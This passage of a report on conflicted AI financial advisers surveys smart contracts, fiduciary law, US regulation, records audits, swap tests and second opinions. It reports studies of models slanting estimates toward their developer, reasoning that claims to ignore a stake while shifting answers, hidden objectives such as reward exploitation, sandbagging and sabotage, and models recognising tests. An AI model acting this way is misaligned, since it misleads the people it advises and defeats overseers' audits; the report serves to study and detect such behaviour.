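Published code lets people check what a program would do, but not whether the operator is running that program. ElizaOS, the framework behind the ai16z agent, is open source, but trading is an optional feature and developers choose from a registry of over 90 plugins. Yu and colleagues note that outsiders can't check which plugins a particular agent uses. If the agent uses a language model, the code also reveals little about its advice, which depends on the model's training and the prompt. Publishing a trading strategy also lets outsiders predict its trades. Fábrega and colleagues point out that outsiders may not need the code if they can query the program as often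 as they like.

*Smart contracts*, programs that a blockchain runs automatically, can go further by enforcing a rule. A contract could enforce a lock-up, limit how much an agent trades, or block the agent from buying any token it has recommended in the last month. Followers can verify these rules for the wallet that the contract controls, but not for the operator's other accounts.

*Attested hardware* is a protected part of a computer that can keep a program's data secret and prove which code is running. An operator could use it to show that an advising agent had a particular prompt and no access to the trading agent's records. The proof wouldn't show that the prompt was fair or that training hadn't biased the model. Fábrega and colleagues suggest a related safeguard, in which developers use secure systems to prove which data they trained a model on.

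Fábrega and colleagues also propose using this hardware to make a private trading strategy harder for insiders to exploit. The private part of the program would produce a range of acceptable trades, and a public part would choose among them with secret random numbers. Followers could verify that the choice was fair, while insiders couldn't predict it exactly. The program would sometimes choose a less profitable trade as a result. A long-term strategy could randomize only the timing of its trades, which might cost very little. They don't claim that this would stop every attack.

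Rewards for whistleblowers could help expose leaks. Someone claiming inside access would submit predictions of the algorithm's trades before they happened. If the secret random numbers made each trade equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, 128 correct predictions in a row would be essentially impossible by luck. The program could then pay the reward without anyone having to judge the claim.

Public wallets show what an agent bought and sold, so they can expose an agent that praised a token while selling it. But Yu and colleagues found that wallets don't show whether a program or a person decided to trade. A commitment that binds only the program does little to make its advice credible if a person can move the money.

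A public wallet can also help outsiders predict an agent's next trade. In one of the simulations by Fábrega and colleagues, the algorithm traded at random times, about twice a day on average. The outsider waited for each trade, estimated when the next one was due, and took a position in advance. The outsider still made a substantial average profit across 256 runs, though it had to take more risk than in an ordinary sandwich attack.

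### Legal duties

Laws can cover accounts that software can't monitor. Allen and colleagues explain that traditional finance avoids the worst of the tradeoff between privacy and fairness because investor protections discourage insiders from exploiting private strategies. Crypto projects outside those rules have to rely more on technical measures.

The broadest legal commitment is a *fiduciary duty*, which requires someone in a position of trust to act in another person's interest. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers can owe one. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* explains that the duty allows honest mistakes but forbids profiting at a client's expense without the client's consent. Unlike a ban on holdings, it can cover commissions, hidden instructions and conflicts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But the exception for consent brings back the problems with disclosure, since a client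 may agree to a conflict without understanding it.

The paper argues that this duty doesn't currently cover conversational AI, but should when a company designs a system to act like a personal adviser. Such a system would have to disclose a serious conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse to answer. For instance, a chatbot whose company took money from payday lenders would have to say so when someone asked about small-business loans.

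One objection is that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. The paper argues that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the system, which seems right for financial advice because the company usually receives the money. Another objection is that a loyal agent might become overbearing and refuse requests it considered unwise. The paper would let the agent give risky information with a warning, but concedes that the boundary is hard to draw.

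Owens and Law (2026) argue in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* that courts and lawmakers already have a model in agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. A real estate agent can't represent both a buyer who wants a low price and a seller who wants a high one. In their example, an AI travel agent would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the customer's needs, instead of the one that pays its developer the biggest kickback. If a company says its AI is too opaque to guarantee loyalty, Owens and Law consider that a reason not to deploy it.

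A duty of loyalty is easier to enforce when an agent books flights than when it recommends investments. A court can compare two fares for the same trip, but a bad investment may have looked reasonable when the agent recommended it. The operator could argue that any single recommendation was an honest mistake, just as an opportunist can in Benabou and Laroque's model.

#### What US regulators have done

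Brokers, like registered investment advisers, keep their existing duties when they use AI. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, says in its guidance *GenAI* that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. The guidance suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record the model version they used, track what agents do and decide where a person should check the agents' work. It also warns that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors.

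These measures would make slanted advice easier to investigate, but they don't limit what a firm or its agent can hold while giving advice. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 FINRA post by Ruppert, lists agents that develop trading strategies and execute trades among the types that firms were exploring. The post says it creates no new legal requirements.

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed stronger rules for brokers and investment advisers that use AI and similar technologies to interact with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the proposal aimed to stop firms from using these tools to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm at the investors' expense. The rules would have applied to an operator that tuned its agent's advice to raise trading revenue.

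The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the SEC doesn't intend to issue final rules based on these proposals and would have to publish a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

A year later, after brokers decided to let customers connect outside agents to their accounts, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC to reconsider the issues (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether those agents, or the people who provide them, will have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. They also asked when a developer would have to register as an investment adviser, and whether a broker keeps all its usual obligations when the customer brings the agent. The letter doesn't change anyone's duties, but it shows how unsettled the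 law is for an agent that the broker doesn't supervise and whose developer isn't registered.

By autumn 2026, regulators were still mostly relying on existing rules and general principles. The SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026). The chairman of the US derivatives regulator promised a "grounded" approach to agents in finance and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). Hong Kong's securities regulator planned guidance that would keep people accountable for what agents do (Srinivasan, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, 2026).

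Even a clear duty deters an operator only if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the profit. Suppose slanted advice would earn an operator $200,000, and a court would impose a $1 million penalty if it discovered the slant. The operator would expect to profit if the chance of discovery was below 20%. If the operator is anonymous, the chance that anyone will pay the penalty may be close to zero.

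## Can audits and second opinions catch slanted advice?

Audits can deter lying by raising the chance that the adviser pays a penalty. Suppose a lie earns $200, an auditor checks one tip in ten, and an audit exposes a lie half the time. The chance of getting caught is 5%, so the penalty must be at least $4,000, or 20 times the gain, to deter the lie.

Many agents don't have $4,000. The less an adviser can pay, the more of its tips the auditor has to check:

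| Most the adviser can pay | Share of tips the auditor must check |
|---|---|
| $4,000 | 10% |
| $1,000 | 40% |
| $400 | 100% |
| Less than $400 | Checking every tip isn't enough |

The penalty therefore usually has to fall on the operator. If the operator is anonymous, a bond posted in advance may be the only money anyone can take. Audits also make bonds fairer, because the adviser can forfeit the bond for lying instead of for being wrong. But if audits wrongly judged 5% of the honest tips they checked to be lies, an honest adviser facing a $4,000 penalty would still lose an average of $20 per tip.

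A smaller penalty is enough if the auditor chooses which tips to check. If the operator has a stake in only one tip in five, an auditor who spends all their time on those tips can check half of them, and the penalty needs to be only $800. But the auditor has to know which tips those are.

### Comparing advice with trades

A *records audit* looks for an operator that profits by trading around its own agent's advice. It has four steps:

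1. List every account the operator controls, including those of affiliated companies and any contracts whose value depends on the same assets.
2. Collect every tip the agent sent, when it sent it, and what information it had at the time.
3. Work out the operator's total position just before each tip and its trades over the following days.
4. Compare those trades with what the operator does at other times.

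Suppose the operator sold a token within two days of 30 out of 50 "buy" tips. If it sells in one out of five ordinary two-day periods, we would expect about ten such sales by chance, and almost never 30.

A pattern of selling after "buy" tips doesn't prove that the tips were false, because an honest agent that sells after publishing good news would leave the same trading record. Checking what the agent knew when it sent each tip helps tell the two cases apart. If it sent a "buy" tip an hour after reading about a serious flaw in the token's code, that is much stronger evidence of a lie than the sale alone.

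The main weakness of a records audit is undisclosed accounts, since an operator can trade through a friend's account or an unregistered wallet. On a public blockchain, the auditor can search for unknown wallets that repeatedly buy just before the agent's tips, but such a wallet might belong to an outsider who has learned to predict the tips. Trading records also don't show commissions, so the auditor needs to see what other companies pay the operator.

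### Changing the stake and asking again

A *swap test* separates slanted advice from honest mistakes by checking whether the advice changes with who profits from it. The auditor asks the agent the same question many times and changes only the stake, by removing it, reversing it or moving it to another product. In the flight-booking study, Wu and colleagues randomly chose the sponsoring airlines in each trial, so a model's preference for a particular airline couldn't explain the results.

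*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used swap tests to look for slant that comes from a model's own values. In one test, a user asked for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and said that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other runs reversed the causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer when nobody mentioned a donation, so an unaffected model would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

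The models' explanations were a poor guide to this slant. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet, while revising their estimates until the estimates fell on the side that helped the good cause.

In another test, closer to investment advice, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Different answers would be justified if a model read the question as being about the particular company, as some might have. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favored Anthropic in a test where the company was only tagged in a tweet and the question was about the whole industry.

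These models earned nothing from their answers, so the results don't show how they would respond to a commission. The results also aren't a fair ranking of the models, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude.

#### How many times to ask

A swap test can reveal a pattern but can't show that any particular answer was slanted, because the agent might have given the same answer without the stake. Smaller shifts in the agent's recommendations take more runs to detect. Suppose an agent recommends its operator's fund half the time when the fund pays no commission, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase at the usual 5% significance level.

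| Recommendation rate with a commission | Runs needed with and without the commission |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 95 each |
| 60% | About 390 each |
| 55% | About 1,570 each |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. A human adviser would notice someone asking the same question 800 times, but an AI agent that starts each conversation with no memory of the others would not. An auditor who runs many tests should also expect false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 honest agents at the 5% significance level, they would wrongly flag one on average.

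A swap test can also miss a slant that came from training, because the model may keep recommending Fund A after its commission ends. The auditor can catch this by switching the funds' names and leaving the facts about them unchanged. If the agent still recommends whichever fund is called "Fund A", it isn't basing its advice on the facts.

Betley and colleagues ran a similar test on AI agents that graded written answers. One model had written all the answers, but they carried the names of different models. Every agent tested gave higher scores to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model.

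### Looking for hidden objectives

An auditor can also investigate the model itself without knowing what slant to look for. Researchers test this by training a model to have a secret goal or habit and asking auditors to find it.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find that objective. The three teams that found it had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, while the fourth could only send it queries. Most people who follow an agent's advice have no more access than the fourth team.

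Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of game in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtle self-promotion or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and then trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behavior was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many opening passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the audited model's internal activity did worse than this tool. On the group of models that was hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

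The investigator could reliably find self-promotion through chat alone, because the promotion appeared in ordinary answers. A model that constantly praises its operator's products should therefore be easier to catch than one that does so only when a customer is about to retire. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so one built on a stronger model might do better.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can also train the model to describe its own habits. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on that does this. An investigator using it succeeded in 59% of runs on the same 56 models, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. On a copy of the model from the 2025 game, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 hidden behaviors but never the objective behind them. Similarly, an auditor might find that an agent favors a dozen funds without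 learning that commissions are the reason.

#### False alarms and lost evidence

An audit can wrongly flag a model that is hiding nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which were hiding their abilities. When the team couldn't train the models, it classified one correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were hiding nothing, largely because the game's designers had given some models harmless oddities, such as switching languages. When it could train them, it classified two correctly. An auditor could make the same mistake with an agent that is simply bad at finance.

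Auditors did better against models that didn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two innocent ones. A researcher with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs.

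The automated agent had found clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarizing about 2,100 test conversations. The researcher found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. An audit of financial advice could fail in the same way if the advising agent slanted only a few large recommendations and the auditor looked only at the average.

### Agents that recognize a test

An agent that behaves well only during audits would pass all of these tests except the records audit, which examines advice it gave to real followers. Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

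Models are less likely to mention that they might be in a test when no one asks them about it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 raised the possibility on its own in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation, although a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to know it was being tested.

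Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. In the robot-control tests in *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the paper found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In the donation experiment, which is the closest of these to financial advice, Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were in an evaluation reduced their slant on average.

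Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by taking real customers' questions, with their permission, and changing only the agent's stake in the answer. They should also sign up as ordinary customers. Otherwise, an operator could connect the auditor to an honest version of the agent and everyone else to a slanted one.

#### Who pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the operator also has a stake, because it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. If such auditors approved every agent, their approval would be as uninformative as advice from an adviser that recommends every token.

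The researcher in the sabotage game worked for Anthropic, which had trained the models. This mattered little because the game was blind and had known answers, but it could matter in an audit that might delay a product. A regulator or trading platform could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all operators. It could also test the auditors by occasionally giving them an agent with a known slant, as researchers do in auditing games.

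### Asking a second adviser

Most followers can't audit an adviser, but they can get a second opinion. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds a second adviser to the Crawford-Sobel game. Both advisers know the truth, and the second hears what the first says before speaking.

If two advisers both want the person they advise to invest too much, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. If one adviser wants that person to invest too much and the other too little, consulting both always helps, because each has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. One message from each still doesn't reveal everything they know, but a chance for rebuttal can make full honesty possible.

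Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that when a decision has more than one part, two advisers can reveal everything even if both are very biased. Suppose a follower is deciding how risky a portfolio to hold and how often to trade. A broker earns money on every trade but gains nothing from extra risk. A fund company earns more on risky funds but gains nothing from extra trading. If both otherwise want the follower to do well, the follower can ask the broker about risk and the fund company about trading.

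The result also covers cases where each adviser has some stake in both parts, as long as their biases don't lie along the same line. But both advisers have to know the truth and act separately. If one company owned the broker and the fund company, it would profit from slanting both answers.

#### Advisers that share a model

As with the traders in Klumpp's model, a second opinion adds little if it comes from the same AI model or the same data. Suppose the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean they always make the same error. Averaging the estimates of ten such advisers reduces the typical error by only 9%, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The average of a million such estimates would still be less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

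Averaging several answers doesn't reduce a slant they share. Someone who asked several Claude models about the AI bubble before investing in Anthropic could mistake their shared bias for independent agreement. A model from another company may help. In the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, Anthropic's coding agent gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from an Anthropic model than to those labeled as coming from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. A user who saw them disagree could suspect that the labels might matter. But both agents favored answers labeled as coming from a more capable model, so comparing them wouldn't expose that bias.

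#### When the adviser expects a second opinion

People increasingly check advice with their own AI assistants, and an adviser can prepare for this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that can predict what the assistant will recommend but doesn't know whether the person will ask it. The person averages their initial view with whatever advice they receive, giving more weight to sources they trust more.

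Suppose the follower initially plans to put 50% of their savings into a fund, and the assistant would also recommend 50%. The adviser wants them to invest 60%. If the follower gives equal weight to each source, the adviser's best recommendations are:

| Chance that the follower asks the assistant | Adviser recommends | Follower invests without asking | Follower invests after asking | Adviser's average squared error |
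|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 60% | – | 0 |
| 60% | 74% | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| 100% | 80% | – | 60% | 0 |

If everyone asks the assistant, the adviser exaggerates enough to cancel the assistant's influence and gets exactly its preferred outcome. The adviser does worst when only some people ask, 60% in this example, because no single recommendation works on both those who ask and those who don't.

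The adviser bears this loss, so followers aren't necessarily worst off at middling levels of use. If 50% is the right amount to invest, people who ask the assistant in the middle case end up closer to it, at 58%. But those who don't ask invest 62%, more than they would if nobody had an assistant, because other people's second opinions have made the adviser exaggerate more.

Followers in this model never ask why the adviser is recommending so much. Someone who knew about the adviser's stake could discount the recommendation or ignore it. The adviser also exaggerates less if extreme recommendations carry a penalty, so audits that impose one could make second opinions more useful.

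In an experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 participants made forecasts with advice labeled as coming from a company's AI and a personal AI. When they saw both, their final forecasts gave about 35% of the weight to their own first guess, 37% to the company's AI and 28% to the personal one. Many didn't get the personal advice when it took effort. They got it in 51% of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds, and in 25% when the code had ten characters. Twenty participants never got it when a code was required.

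An adviser can't slant its advice to cancel out a second opinion that it can't predict. A follower could therefore use an assistant that knows private details of their finances, or ask the assistant for a recommendation before hearing the adviser's and decide in advance how much weight to give each.
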